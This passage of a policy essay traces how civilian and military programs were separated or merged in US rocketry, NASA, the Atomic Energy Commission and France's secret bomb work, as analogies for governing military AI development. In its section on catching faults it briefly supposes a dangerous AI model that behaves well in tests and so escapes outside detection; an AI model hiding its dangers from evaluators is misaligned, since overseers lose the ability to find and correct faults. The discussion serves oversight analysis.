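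In August 1957 an Air Force general, an Army general and Wilson's missile adviser began trying to choose between Thor and Jupiter. They were still asking for more test data when Sputnik went up in October, and the administration then decided to produce both. Officials wanted intermediate-range missiles as fast as possible, according to Time's *Defense Retreat from Pessimism*, which compared the decision with the wartime production of both the B-17 and B-24 heavy bombers. Thor went to Britain, and Jupiter to Italy and Turkey.

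Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Great Missile Hoax*, written from the Air Force's side of the quarrel, argues that in a critical field the government should pay for two programs as long as they are serious rivals in schedule, performance and technology, and drop one when they no longer are. This test is sensible but hard to apply while both programs are running, and in 1957 a committee with a general from each service could not tell which was weaker.

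A civilian firewall displaced none of this work, since both programs were military and almost three years old when NASA opened. Wilson's range limit was a different kind of restriction, because it divided military work between two services, but it shows how a restriction can leave a gap. Wilson had forbidden the Army to operate long-range missiles but not to develop them, and the Army used that gap to continue Jupiter until Sputnik changed the politics. A charter that barred an AI program from fielding weapons but let it do the research would leave a similar gap.

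### The Army's rocket team joins NASA

Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of Germany's V-2 rocket, was the leading engineer at the Army Ballistic Missile Agency in Huntsville, Alabama, which developed Jupiter. Eisenhower's officials wanted the first American satellite to look as unmilitary as possible, so they chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which had no direct link to a weapon, and the White House forbade von Braun's agency to develop satellites. His team expected Vanguard to fail and found a way around the ban. In late 1956 one of von Braun's colleagues approached the physicist James Van Allen about scientific instruments, and the Army's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California began building a satellite. Day, in *Invitation to Struggle*, a history of civilian and military relations in space, calls this work "both clandestine and forbidden".

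After Sputnik, the Army got permission to launch a satellite. Explorer I reached orbit on 31 January 1958, eight weeks after a Vanguard rocket blew up on its launch pad on national television. This episode supports one part of the displacement argument, that a ban can drive work into secrecy. But this ban kept a military team away from a scientific project, and the hidden work stayed inside the Army and proved useful as a backup.

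NASA opened in October 1958 with little experience of building satellites or large rockets. The Army had plenty of that experience, and on 3 December it handed over the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. It was slower to give up von Braun's team, which brought a large budget with it. In September 1959 the defense secretary put the Air Force in charge of military launch vehicles, which he expected to include Saturn, the team's very large space rocket. But officials could find no military need for a rocket that size, and Saturn went to NASA that autumn. Most of the team followed between March and July 1960. Day lists 150 German scientists and engineers, 3,900 agency personnel and 2,500 missile and satellite technicians, though these groups may overlap.

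So creating a civilian agency drew military capacity into it, but also produced a new kind of duplication, because the Air Force kept its own rockets. In July 1961 NASA proposed a joint study of large launch vehicles. By the time the study appeared in September 1962, both sides had distanced themselves from it, and they went on to develop the Saturn and Titan families separately. Day traces this split to the Eisenhower administration's decision, made without much thought about overlap, to give NASA its own rocket builders. NASA's separate status therefore helped cause the duplication, but the second program it created was the open, civilian one.

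The Air Force hoped to get the work back. In April 1960 its chief of staff, Thomas White, wrote to his staff that they should cooperate with NASA as much as possible, even if that meant giving up some technical talent, because NASA would be closely associated with the military, "if not eventually combined" with it. The letter leaked to Overton Brooks, who chaired the House space committee and read it as a plan to take over NASA. White denied this at hearings in March 1961, and President Kennedy assured Brooks in writing that he had no intention of subordinating NASA to the Pentagon. Military demand put pressure on the civilian institution itself, as it did with the civil clauses in Japan and at DESY.

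### Two coordinating bodies

The Space Act also set up a Civilian-Military Liaison Committee through which NASA and the Defense Department were to keep each other "fully and currently informed", but it failed within months. At a meeting on launch vehicles in December 1958, NASA described Vega, an upper stage it planned to put on the Atlas missile. The Air Force described its own upper stages but left out the Agena B, which it was considering for the Corona and SAMOS spy satellites.

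NASA signed contracts for Vega in March and May 1959. In April and June the Air Force settled the details of the Agena B and authorized its development without telling NASA. News of it spread gradually, and in December NASA canceled Vega as redundant, at a loss of $16 million. Congress's auditors put most of the blame on the Air Force. The sum was small, but the illustrative model leaves out this kind of loss. A secret program can make an open one waste money, because the open program's managers do not know what already exists.

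In September 1960 NASA and the Pentagon replaced the committee with an Aeronautics and Astronautics Coordinating Board. The board lasted longer than the committee, and Day says that its importance varied with the issue and the people involved. A document that David collected records the 36th meeting of its panel on uncrewed spacecraft in April 1964, so the panel had met about ten times a year. It was discussing a joint program of satellites to measure the Earth's shape, and five of them flew by 1968. Coordination was weaker where secrecy was involved. The Defense Department refused to give NASA most of the raw measurements from its own satellites. The dispute reached President Johnson in 1968, and David found no sign that anyone resolved it.

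### Dyna-Soar and the Manned Orbiting Laboratory

*Into the Unknown Together* (Erickson 2005) counts five United States programs to put people in space between Sputnik and the first Moon landing. NASA ran three of them, Mercury, Gemini and Apollo, and carried them all out. The Air Force ran the other two, and the government canceled both, Dyna-Soar in December 1963 and the Manned Orbiting Laboratory in June 1969.

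Dyna-Soar, short for "dynamic soaring", was a winged craft. A rocket would boost it to the edge of space or into orbit, and a pilot would glide it home. The Air Force formed the program on 10 October 1957, six days after Sputnik, by combining studies of a rocket bomber, a reconnaissance craft and a research vehicle. Over the years its supporters proposed using the craft to photograph the Soviet Union, drop up to two nuclear warheads on it, or destroy its satellites. Day thinks they already wanted to fly Air Force pilots in space and were looking for a reason.

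In August 1958 Eisenhower gave NASA responsibility for human spaceflight, and it took over the Air Force's plan for a simple crewed capsule. The best arguments for sending people into space, scientific research and national prestige, now applied to NASA's program rather than the Air Force's. The Air Force kept its Dyna-Soar spaceplane and did not complain much about losing the capsule. But to justify sending up its own pilots, it now had to show that a pilot could do something of military value that a machine could not do more cheaply.

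In 1962 Air Force planners became interested in a military version of NASA's Gemini capsule, which they called Blue Gemini. That November NASA's leaders went to the Pentagon to discuss a larger military share in the program. Defense Secretary McNamara surprised them by proposing to merge NASA's Gemini office with the Air Force's and move everything to the Defense Department. NASA's administrator, James Webb, refused even a joint management board, arguing that Gemini was vital to reaching the Moon. McNamara settled for a planning board that changed little.

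The firewall came up in March 1963, when McNamara, who was interested in using Dyna-Soar as a shared test vehicle, discussed it with officials from NASA and Boeing. A NASA official warned that this might conflict with the Space Act, since NASA was not supposed to take part in weapons development. McNamara answered scornfully that he would change the law if necessary. He never had to try, but his reply shows that a civilian agency's legal protection lasts only as long as Congress and the president support it.

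McNamara canceled Dyna-Soar on 10 December 1963. Its costs were rising as it moved from research to construction. Uncrewed satellites could do some of its proposed missions sooner and for less money, and there was little need for the bombing mission. Erickson stresses that McNamara had come to see Dyna-Soar as largely redundant beside Gemini. Day adds that the administration had political reasons not to want a piloted space bomber after the Cuban missile crisis and the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests. In a last attempt to save Dyna-Soar, the Air Staff suggested canceling Gemini instead.

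As consolation the Air Force got the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, a small space station that crews would reach in Gemini capsules. Its first purpose was to find out whether people were useful for military work in orbit. By 1968 it had a definite mission, in which the crew would operate a large camera that could make out four-inch details on the ground and report what they saw almost at once. Corona's film could take more than a day to reach Washington. Day calls the laboratory the largest single item in the defense budget, which is hard to believe during the Vietnam War unless he means the largest development project, but it was an obvious target for cuts. It was also competing with a new CIA satellite for money within the NRO. Meanwhile, the Air Force modified a California launch complex for the laboratory that was first intended for Dyna-Soar. By the time planners chose the site for the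 Shuttle, the complex had cost billions of dollars and had never launched a rocket.

*The Evolution of the NASA-DoD Relationship from Sputnik to the Lunar Landing* (Erickson, 1997) describes both programs as "largely classified". The public knew that they existed, however, whereas the NRO's existence was secret. As a reconnaissance program with astronauts, the laboratory attracted attention that Corona had avoided. Florida's members of Congress were angry that it would fly from California and wanted to know why. Vice President Hubert Humphrey complained in 1968 that it could not fly without "Walter Cronkite looking over your shoulder", meaning the country's best-known television newsman.

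NASA's civilian charter did not lead to Dyna-Soar, which began almost a year before NASA opened and grew out of older studies. The Manned Orbiting Laboratory fits the displacement argument better. NASA refused to share control of Gemini in January 1963, and by the end of the year the Pentagon had its own program using the same capsule. If NASA had been a joint agency, it might have run the military experiments itself. Two facts weaken this explanation. Air Force planners were already working on a military space station based on Gemini hardware in June 1962, five months before McNamara proposed merging the programs, and Webb's objection to the merger concerned the Moon landing rather than weapons.

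NASA's programs may even have shortened the life of the Air Force's. Erickson's dissertation attributes the laboratory's cancellation largely to the belief that it duplicated what NASA could do. His later book says that neither program failed at NASA's urging and describes a mix of financial, political and institutional causes. These accounts are compatible, because NASA's own flights could make a military space station look unnecessary even if NASA never lobbied against one.

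### The Space Shuttle as a joint program

In 1969, with Apollo near its end, NASA wanted a reusable spacecraft, and its leaders thought they would need the Pentagon's support to win White House approval for one. NASA and the Pentagon signed an agreement in February 1970. The program would be unclassified and open to foreign partners, but the Air Force would state its requirements. Those requirements changed the design.

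| Feature | NASA's early plan | Air Force requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Payload bay | 14 by 45 feet | 15 by 60 feet |
| Sideways range when landing | Limited | 1,100 miles |
| Wings | Small and straight | Larger and delta-shaped |

The Air Force said that 71 of the 149 military payloads it expected to launch between 1981 and 1990 would not fit in the smaller bay. It also required sideways range because its spy satellites needed to pass over the poles and so had to launch from California. If a flight went wrong early, the Shuttle had to get back to California rather than come down in the Soviet Union with a secret satellite on board. By then the Earth's rotation would have carried the landing site well to one side of the Shuttle's path, so the Shuttle needed big wings to reach it. NASA accepted both demands and, as David notes, paid most of the cost of a craft larger than it needed. The Defense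 Department paid for the California launch site and an upper stage, but refused to pay for any of the orbiters.

To justify that cost, NASA needed nearly all American satellites to fly on the Shuttle, which meant giving up other rockets. Many Air Force officers disliked the idea, but their civilian superiors agreed to it. In 1981 President Reagan ordered that all government payloads fly on the Shuttle once it could carry them. Engineers modified several national security satellites, which could then fly only on the Shuttle.

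The Shuttle never met the plan. NASA had at first hoped for 60 flights a year, but by the early 1980s it could not meet even a revised schedule of 34 in total through 1985. Each flight cost the Air Force almost $300 million. The orbiters also fell short of their design payload and could not have launched any reconnaissance satellite from California. In 1985, after a long fight with NASA, the Pentagon won approval to buy ten large expendable rockets, later called Titan IVs.

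They were not ready when the *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986. The Shuttle did not fly again for almost three years. Satellites built for it piled up in storage, and several other rockets failed at about the same time. According to Day, the United States had only one reconnaissance satellite in orbit for some years. The Shuttle flew two dedicated classified missions before the accident and eight more between 1988 and 1992. After that, the Defense Department went back to launching all its satellites on separate rockets.

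Military use also brought secrecy into NASA. According to David, the Shuttle was the agency's deepest cooperation with the defense and intelligence agencies, and the only time it gave classified missions priority, used a secure control system and withheld mission information from the public. In February 1984, after astronauts had photographed Soviet facilities, the White House told NASA to review later pictures with those agencies. But most of the secrecy applied to only ten flights, and the public could follow the rest. This is some evidence that managers can keep classified work in one part of a program, which is the best case for doing without a firewall in the illustrative model.

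The other effects were much harder to confine. Every flight used the larger craft, and one accident stopped both civilian and military launches. The Shuttle is an imperfect test of merging two programs, because the Pentagon kept its own space organisations and NASA's forecasts would have been too optimistic with or without military customers. But the duplication that looked wasteful in 1957 had some value as a backup. Separate rockets would have left the military less exposed to NASA's accident, just as von Braun's unauthorised satellite had given the country a second chance after Vanguard failed.

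### Answers to the four questions

The Manned Orbiting Laboratory was the only one of these military programs that began after NASA did, and it came from an older Air Force ambition. These histories cite no document that gives the Space Act as a reason for starting it.

Crewed military spaceflight is one of the few clear examples of barred work lapsing rather than moving elsewhere. The Air Force wanted it for more than a decade and had money and contractors, but still ended up without it. That counts against the assumption that work the military persistently wants will always be done somewhere. But the lapse was partial, since uncrewed satellites took over the reconnaissance that the crews would have done, and it had more to do with cost than with any legal bar. A military AI program would be less likely to lapse for this reason if its systems were cheaper than the alternatives, as robotic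 satellites were cheaper than astronauts.

Keeping the civilian and military programs separate affected secrecy less than the displacement argument suggests. The laboratory's camera would have been classified at NASA too, judging by the Shuttle, whose secret payloads stayed secret under a civilian operator. The clearest harm from secrecy between the two organisations was the money wasted on Vega.

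The oversight record is mixed but better than the NRO's. In *Findings Resulting From Initial Review of the Ballistic Missile Programs* (1960), the General Accounting Office, the auditing arm of Congress, examined how the Air Force managed Thor and, in less depth, two intercontinental missiles. The auditors had to rely on "limited information made available to us" for one question about missile fuel, but they could still report an unwarranted delay in building test facilities for Thor. Defense secretaries and presidents repeatedly reviewed the two crewed programs and stopped both. Members of Congress could not see everything inside the laboratory, but they knew it existed and could argue about its launch site, purpose and budget.

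## The Atomic Energy Commission: weapons work inside a civilian agency

If a firewall pushes weapons work into a more secret program, the obvious remedy is to let the civilian agency do that work itself. The displacement argument favors this alternative, and the closest historical test of it is the Atomic Energy Commission. From 1947 to 1975 this civilian body designed and built the United States' nuclear weapons and also ran reactor, medical and physics research. Congress oversaw it through a permanent committee that had far more power than the few members of Congress who knew about the early spy satellites.

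### The 1946 Act

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission after a dispute over who should take over the wartime bomb project from the Army. An earlier bill stalled in the Senate because some of its provisions seemed to let the military keep its influence indirectly, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Under the law that passed, the U.S. Congress's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), the president appointed five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and the Army handed over its weapons, factories, nuclear material and technical data. The commission owned all the fissionable material in the country. Nobody, including other federal agencies, could make a nuclear weapon without its authorization. The president had to approve weapons production at least once a year. He could also direct the commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces, or to let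 them make their own.

Congress meant the commission to serve military as well as peaceful purposes. It made every civilian aim subject to "the paramount objective of assuring the common defense and security", and it required a member of the armed forces to run the commission's Division of Military Application. It also created a Military Liaison Committee of Army and Navy representatives. The commission had to tell this committee about all weapons matters, and the committee had to tell the commission about all the armed services' atomic work. If the committee objected to a commission decision, it could complain to the secretaries of the two services, and either secretary could take the matter to the president.

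Congress set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to review the commission's work from outside. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". Every bill on atomic energy went to the committee, which could hire its own experts and subpoena witnesses and documents. Its members could therefore see the work and had the power to change it. However, the Act left a gap in the accounts by allowing Congress to appropriate money that the commission would account for only by its own certificate.

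Section 10 of the Act defined "restricted data" as all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power. Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies a document, but restricted data was secret from its creation, whoever produced it, until the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. The maximum penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States was death. The FBI had to investigate everyone before the commission could employ them.

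Civilian nuclear power was therefore as secret as the bomb at the start. Congress did tell the commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that science needs, and let it release what information it liked. But the commission would have to decide case by case what to release, and the officials deciding would often be the ones whom publication might embarrass.

### What the Joint Committee saw and changed

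The Joint Committee learned a great deal about the weapons program. By the autumn of 1951, Commissioner Henry Smyth had told it that yield estimates for the first true hydrogen device ranged from one to fifty megatons. This comes from *Notes for Chapter Fourteen*, published for *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, Gregg Herken's history of the bomb scientists, which draws heavily on the committee's files, including regular status reports on the hydrogen bomb and memos on individual physicists' opinions.

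The committee used its knowledge to press for more weapons. In 1951 its chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, got the Senate to pass a nonbinding resolution to "go all-out in atomic development and production". His staff director, William Borden, and the committee's counsel, John Walker, gathered complaints from scientists and Pentagon officials who thought the commission was moving too slowly. Some of these contacts were secret even from the informants' superiors. In April 1952 Borden warned McMahon that one source, "Mr. X", would lose his job if the interview became known.

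This was real oversight, because outsiders heard criticism that the agency's leaders would have preferred to contain, and they acted on it. But these outsiders wanted the same product as the agency and disagreed with it mainly about speed. The scientists who urged restraint had less success. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory during the war, chaired the commission's General Advisory Committee, a group of nine civilians appointed by the president. In *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2018), McMillan describes a campaign in 1952 by officials and rival scientists to keep him from another term. McMahon helped to broker his departure. Two other members whose terms were expiring left at the same time. Like Oppenheimer, they had opposed a crash program for the hydrogen bomb.

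Very little of this reached the public. Eighteen members of Congress could ask about the size of the nuclear stockpile, but they could not tell their voters the answer. Later in 1952 Oppenheimer chaired a State Department panel on disarmament. According to McMillan, the panel particularly criticized the lack of public information about the stockpile, since Americans had not learned even minimal facts about its size.

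### The radiation experiments

In 1945 doctors working for the wartime bomb project began injecting hospital patients with plutonium to learn how the body retains it. The commission took over responsibility for the records in 1947. In January 1994 President Clinton appointed an Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate these and other experiments from 1944 to 1974, along with deliberate releases of radiation into the environment. Its *Final Report* (1995) is 925 pages long.

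The committee found that the new civilian agency tightened the secrecy. Hymer Friedell, a doctor from the Army's project, had recommended releasing a report on some of the injections. On 28 February 1947 a commission official overruled him in a document quoted in *Human Radiation Experiments*, on the Department of Energy's website. The official called the report "the most dangerous" because it described injecting plutonium into people and gave the places and the autopsy results. He thought it unlikely that the doctors had acted without consent but noted that the report did not mention consent. He also wrote that the report's coldly scientific manner "would have a very poor effect on the public".

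In a memo of 17 April 1947, which Valtin (2012) reproduces on a blog, the commission turned this judgment into policy. It asked staff not to release any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". Neither reason concerns national security. The commission was protecting itself from patients and their families with a power that Congress had given it to protect bomb designs.

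By May, the office that reviewed documents for release had extended the rule to routine health checks on plant workers and to accidental exposures, treating both as human experiments, according to the committee's notes on DOE's site. An Army colonel replied that only the deliberate introduction of radioactive material into the body needed to be secret, so on this point too a military officer wanted less secrecy than the civilian agency was practicing.

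The law did not bar the Joint Committee from seeing these records, since the commission owed it full information about all its activities. But a committee can subpoena a document only if it suspects the document exists, and the Joint Committee's members were thinking about bombs. Most Americans learned of the injections from newspaper reports in 1993. *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (American Institute of Physics, 1995) quotes the advisory committee's judgment that secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation itself.

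This is strong evidence that classification brought in for weapons work can hide faults elsewhere in a program. The experiments were medical research, and the commission hid them with classification powers it had because it also made bombs. But civilian research without any classification has hidden abuses too, so the comparison needs some caution. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. The study was possible to find because its doctors published their results in medical journals, but it still took 40 years for anyone to stop it.

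### Fallout from Nevada

The commission had more trouble hiding fallout because it landed on people outside the program. The commission began testing bombs in Nevada in January 1951. After the tests of spring 1953, thousands of sheep died in and around southern Utah. The commission denied that radiation was to blame. Ranchers sued the government, and a federal judge ruled against them in 1956. He had the authority to make the government pay, but he apparently didn't have all the evidence. In 1982, after more records had come out, he concluded that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court reversed that ruling.

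Outsiders still learned about fallout decades sooner than about the injections. In 1954 a test at Bikini, in the Pacific, irradiated Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, which no agency could keep secret. In 1955 the Rockefeller Foundation paid the National Academy of Sciences to study the effects of radiation, and in 1957 the Joint Committee held public hearings on fallout. The committee did useful work on fallout, but only after physical evidence had appeared outside the commission's sites and scientists outside the commission could take their own measurements.

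### Custody of finished weapons

Merging the programs gave civilians control over making nuclear weapons, but they did not keep control of the weapons themselves for long. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, notes that the Act does not mention the use of nuclear weapons. The Act also let the president transfer them to the armed forces without a new law. President Truman refused to do so in 1948, but in April 1951, after the Korean War had begun, he released nine bomb cores to the Air Force.

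The commission went on designing and building the weapons, but the military now held some of them and planned to deploy them, according to a history from Y-12, the government's uranium plant in Tennessee. Gordon Dean, the commission's chairman from 1950 to 1953, held out for some civilian part in any decision to use them. The official history by Hewlett and Duncan, *Atomic Shield*, lists a "new formula for custody of the stockpile" among the events of 1952. By the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the weapons. (Hewlett and Duncan worked from classified files, but The President and the Bomb warns that commission officials could change their text.)

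So the civilian agency kept the stages that needed its laboratories and factories but lost the stage that needed only the finished product. A merged AI program could face the same problem sooner, because the armed forces would need only a copy of the model weights.

### The second weapons laboratory

In 1951 Los Alamos was the only American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. Edward Teller, the physicist who had pushed longest for a hydrogen bomb, believed Los Alamos was neglecting that work, and he wanted a rival laboratory. According to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, one of his early plans was for a laboratory of 50 scientists in Boulder, Colorado. Oppenheimer's advisory committee rejected the idea, arguing that the fission and fusion processes in a hydrogen bomb were too intertwined to separate and that a new laboratory would weaken Los Alamos.

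Thomas Murray, the one commissioner who agreed with Teller, telephoned Ernest Lawrence in December 1951. Lawrence ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley and had spare room at Livermore, 40 miles away, where he was building a huge accelerator to make material for bombs. Lawrence sent a young physicist, Herbert York, to ask around and then draw up plans. Meanwhile, McMahon asked the Defense Department for a formal report on the need for a second laboratory. McMillan calls this request the turning point.

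| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1951 | Advisory committee rejects a second laboratory for the second time |
| February 1952 | It rejects one for the third time |
| 9 March | Defense Secretary Robert Lovett writes to McMahon, praising Los Alamos |
| 19 March | Teller briefs Lovett and the three service secretaries |
| Late March | Lovett urges immediate consideration of a new laboratory |
| 30 April | Advisory committee meets and suggests inviting Berkeley to help with testing |
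| 27 May | Commission decides to ask the University of California to do so |
| 2 September | Livermore opens |

David Griggs, the chief scientist of the Air Force, arranged Teller's briefing and drafted the memo in which Lovett reversed himself. Griggs's superior, Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter, encouraged several more briefings around Washington. McMillan writes that these briefings came with a threat that the Air Force might set up its own laboratory if the commission refused. Teller believed that the Air Force had promised him one in Chicago. Tom Ramos (2020) writes in *The Second Weapons Lab* that the Air Force tried to establish one near Chicago with the University of Illinois.

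Griggs asked Pentagon lawyers whether the Air Force had the authority to carry out the threat, and *Brotherhood of the Bomb* describes the answer as unclear. The uncertainty came from the 1946 Act, in which Congress had said that the ban on making weapons did not prohibit weapons research. The Air Force could therefore probably have hired physicists to draw designs. But the commission owned all the fissionable material and could not give any applicant enough to build a bomb, so the Air Force would have needed the commission's help or an order from the president to test a design. The threat therefore depended on whether the Air Force could persuade Truman, which became much more likely once Lovett was on its side.

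### Did the threat change the commission's mind?

Dean and Oppenheimer, the two leading opponents, later gave a different reason for accepting Livermore. In testimony that Hacker (1993) cites in *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore*, both said the supply of able young Berkeley physicists and an existing site had helped change their minds. Hacker was the laboratory's historian, and his account centers on Lawrence and York rather than Teller. In May 1951 York's group had measured the temperature of a thermonuclear reaction during a Pacific bomb test. York thought offering this group and its buildings, rather than a new laboratory "somewhere", had "changed the nature of the argument" because this option would cost less and could start at once.

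Their testimony came from the 1954 hearing on Oppenheimer's security clearance, where his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was an issue. Oppenheimer had an obvious interest in presenting his change of mind as a reasonable response to new facts. Hacker himself writes that by early 1952 the commission "could no longer resist intense pressure" from Teller and the Air Force, and he treats Livermore as the convenient way to give in.

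McMillan puts more weight on the lobbying, especially by Griggs and Finletter. She also says Lawrence wanted a weapons laboratory to save face after his accelerator had become an embarrassment. Ramos objects to histories that credit everything to Teller's briefing. He traces the meeting to Griggs's long acquaintance with Lawrence's circle, and says Dean gave way in a subcommittee of the National Security Council after the Pentagon and the secretary of state had both backed a second laboratory. In his account, the decisive pressure came through normal government channels, and the Air Force got its way without having to leave the commission's system.

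The dates best fit a mixture of these accounts. The Berkeley physicists had proved themselves by May 1951 and the Livermore site was available earlier, yet the advisers still said no that December and again in February. The Pentagon's reversal was the largest change between then and the end of April. Pressure probably explains why the commission acted that spring, and Lawrence's offer why it chose Livermore. The threat of an Air Force laboratory was part of that pressure, but no document in these accounts shows Dean giving it as his reason. He had just as much cause to fear that Lovett would go to the president.

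The commission was allowed to do weapons work, and Los Alamos was already working on the hydrogen bomb. The Air Force still threatened to take the work elsewhere because it disliked the agency's pace and its advisers' views. Merging civilian and military work therefore does not remove the pressure behind displacement. A civilian AI agency that accepted military work but delayed a model over safety concerns might face the same threat, and might weaken its standards to keep the work.

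The staff of the Joint Committee, which oversaw the commission, was as willing as the Air Force to consider placing the work outside the agency. McMillan describes a suggestion by Borden or Walker that an eminent private scientist gather a small group to work on the hydrogen bomb and then ask the commission for money.

Absorbing the new laboratory did help oversight. Livermore operated under the commission's existing contract with the University of California, so the same commissioners and Joint Committee could follow its work. An Air Force laboratory would have answered first to the Air Force, but its work would not have been hidden from the commission, because the Act already required the Military Liaison Committee to report the services' atomic work to it.

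### Results of the second laboratory

Los Alamos soon weakened the case against it by setting off the first true hydrogen device, Mike, on 1 November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. Mike exploded with the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT. Teller later told a friend that he would not have insisted on a second laboratory if he had known that Los Alamos could do it. Livermore's first two tests failed. The Joint Committee had intervened forcefully to correct a fault that was at least much smaller than it believed.

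The new laboratory nevertheless grew quickly. It opened with 123 people, and within two years it had well over a thousand and a budget of $14 million. York's early plans included research on fusion as a source of energy, partly to attract people "who might not be attracted purely by weapons research", according to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. This slightly supports the claim that a firewall helps recruitment, though York's solution was to offer civilian research in the same laboratory.

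Competition gave each laboratory an expert critic with access to its classified work. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) calls the rivalry productive and says that Livermore was meant to pursue different designs. McMillan concludes that the two laboratories together produced a vast arsenal of superfluous weapons. Both can be right, because a rival laboratory may find flaws in a bomb design without asking whether the bomb is needed.

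### The chance of catching a fault

Outsiders' chance of catching a fault in this merged program depended heavily on whether anyone with access wanted to look for it. Teller, the Air Force and a Senate chairman were looking for slow progress on the hydrogen bomb, and their complaint reached the defense secretary even though the commission's leaders thought it was wrong. Nobody with similar influence was looking for the plutonium injections. The chance of detection also depended on whether the fault left traces outside the program's sites, as fallout did.

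A dangerous AI model that behaves well in tests would be more like the injections than the fallout, because outsiders would have nothing to measure until someone used it. For faults of that kind, the commission's record supports the lower of the two chances for a merged program in the illustrative model, and suggests that the program's medical and scientific work would suffer a similar loss. The record does not show that a separate military program would have done better, since the Army's bomb project had started the injections and also kept them secret.

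A rival laboratory with full clearances would raise the chance of catching technical faults. Livermore and Los Alamos checked each other's bombs, but neither had the job of checking how the commission treated hospital patients.

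## Hidden bomb research in France and Sweden

The US Atomic Energy Commission kept its bomb designs secret, but the public knew that it made bombs. French officials hid their entire early weapons program inside an atomic agency whose declared aims were peaceful. In Sweden, parliament let a defense research institute study protection against nuclear attack but not the design of a Swedish bomb, and some design work continued under the name of protection research. France tested a bomb in 1960, but Sweden never built one.

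### French law and French policy

General de Gaulle's provisional government founded the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy commission, on 30 October 1945. Its founding text, the *Ordonnance instituant un Commissariat français à l'énergie atomique* (Journal officiel de la République française, 1945), directed the CEA to research the use of atomic energy in science, industry and national defense, so no French law barred it from weapons work.

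France's commitment to peaceful atomic work was only declared policy. Its delegate told the United Nations in June 1946 that his government had given its atomic scientists purely peaceful aims. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the Nobel laureate who directed scientific work at France's atomic energy commission (CEA) as high commissioner, opposed a French bomb. In 1939, however, his team had filed a secret patent on explosive uses of a chain reaction, including weapons. The government dismissed Joliot-Curie, a communist, in April 1950. CEA (2025), an official history of the commission's weapons division, attributes the dismissal to his ties to the party and his resulting hostility to a French bomb. France had no bomb project at the time, so Cold War suspicion of communists probably mattered more than his views on the bomb. But his dismissal removed the insider best placed to object when a project did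 begin.

In July 1952 the National Assembly debated a five-year atomic energy plan worth 38 billion francs, which would pay for plutonium-producing reactors at Marcoule, in southern France. Communist deputies proposed an amendment to ban France from making nuclear weapons. Félix Gaillard, the junior minister behind the plan, replied that it would be strange for France to renounce on principle a means of defense that so many other countries were building. A large majority rejected the amendment, which left the option open without approving a bomb. The first Marcoule reactor started up in 1956 and could make about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year. The reactors also supplied electricity, and according to Reflets de la physique's *The technological priorities of French nuclear power*, the military purpose of the plutonium stayed confidential until 1958.

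Two proposed European treaties might have restricted a French bomb program. The draft treaty for a European Defence Community would have limited each member to 500 grams of plutonium a year. An early plan for Euratom, the European atomic energy community, would have required the other members' consent before any country started a bomb program. Pierre Guillaumat, the CEA's administrator general from 1951 to 1958, campaigned against both. The Assembly rejected the defense treaty in August 1954, for reasons that went well beyond plutonium. In the Euratom talks, according to CVCE, an archive on European integration, French negotiators refused any limit on their country's atomic freedom. Neither restriction took effect, so supporters of a French bomb never had to evade them.

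### The Bureau d'études générales

Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France took the first practical steps in late 1954. In November his government set up a Committee on Nuclear Explosives under General Jean Crépin, and on 24 December the committee gave him a plan by the physicist Yves Rocard and the military engineer Paul Chanson. They recommended building two reactors able to make 70 to 80 kilograms of plutonium a year, a test site in the Sahara and a network to detect nuclear tests. The design team would work inside the CEA under the uninformative name Bureau d'études générales, or General Studies Office.

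Mendès France met the senior officials concerned at the foreign ministry two days later. According to the CEA's history, they concluded that France had to decide to launch programs for nuclear weapons and nuclear submarines, that the weapons decision would stay secret, and that the defense minister would put a draft decision to the cabinet. Involving the full cabinet would have made the decision harder to keep secret. The government fell in February 1955 without making a formal decision, but it had created the Bureau on 29 December, and officials continued the work. The history treats the Bureau's creation as proof that Mendès France was committed to a bomb. That may be right, but the CEA was writing about its own origins and had a reason to want a prime minister's authority behind them.

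The Bureau started with five employees, according to *The Real Story Behind the Making of the French Hydrogen Bomb* (Billaud and Journé, 2008). Billaud joined the Bureau in 1954 and later coordinated the preparations for the first test. Guillaumat knew its head, Colonel Albert Buchalet, from the Free French intelligence service. The French secret service provided money for an estate at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, and the buyers gave a false explanation of its purpose. This was a cover story, like NASA's about the U-2, but in France the civilian agency was doing the hidden work itself.

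Billaud and Journé write that a French bomb had little political support. Scientists opposed it, with rare exceptions such as Rocard, and so did the United States. Many French decision makers did not want an expensive long-term program during the colonial wars in Indochina and Algeria. The Bureau's work was legal, but it could have lost staff, money or foreign goodwill if that work had become public.

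Most of the money came through agreements between ministries. On 20 May 1955 the defense minister, the minister responsible for the CEA and a representative of the finance ministry signed an agreement that provided 20 billion francs from the defense budget for a third reactor, a plutonium plant and a nuclear-powered ship. According to Billaud and Journé, it also explicitly made the CEA responsible for developing nuclear weapons, a job that the Defense Ministry's armaments department had always wanted. On the same day the government issued a secret decree for a 100-billion-franc plan to develop military uses of atomic energy, more than two and a half times the size of the public plan of 1952. A second agreement, in November 1956, assigned the CEA to build a prototype and carry out test explosions, with support from the armed forces.

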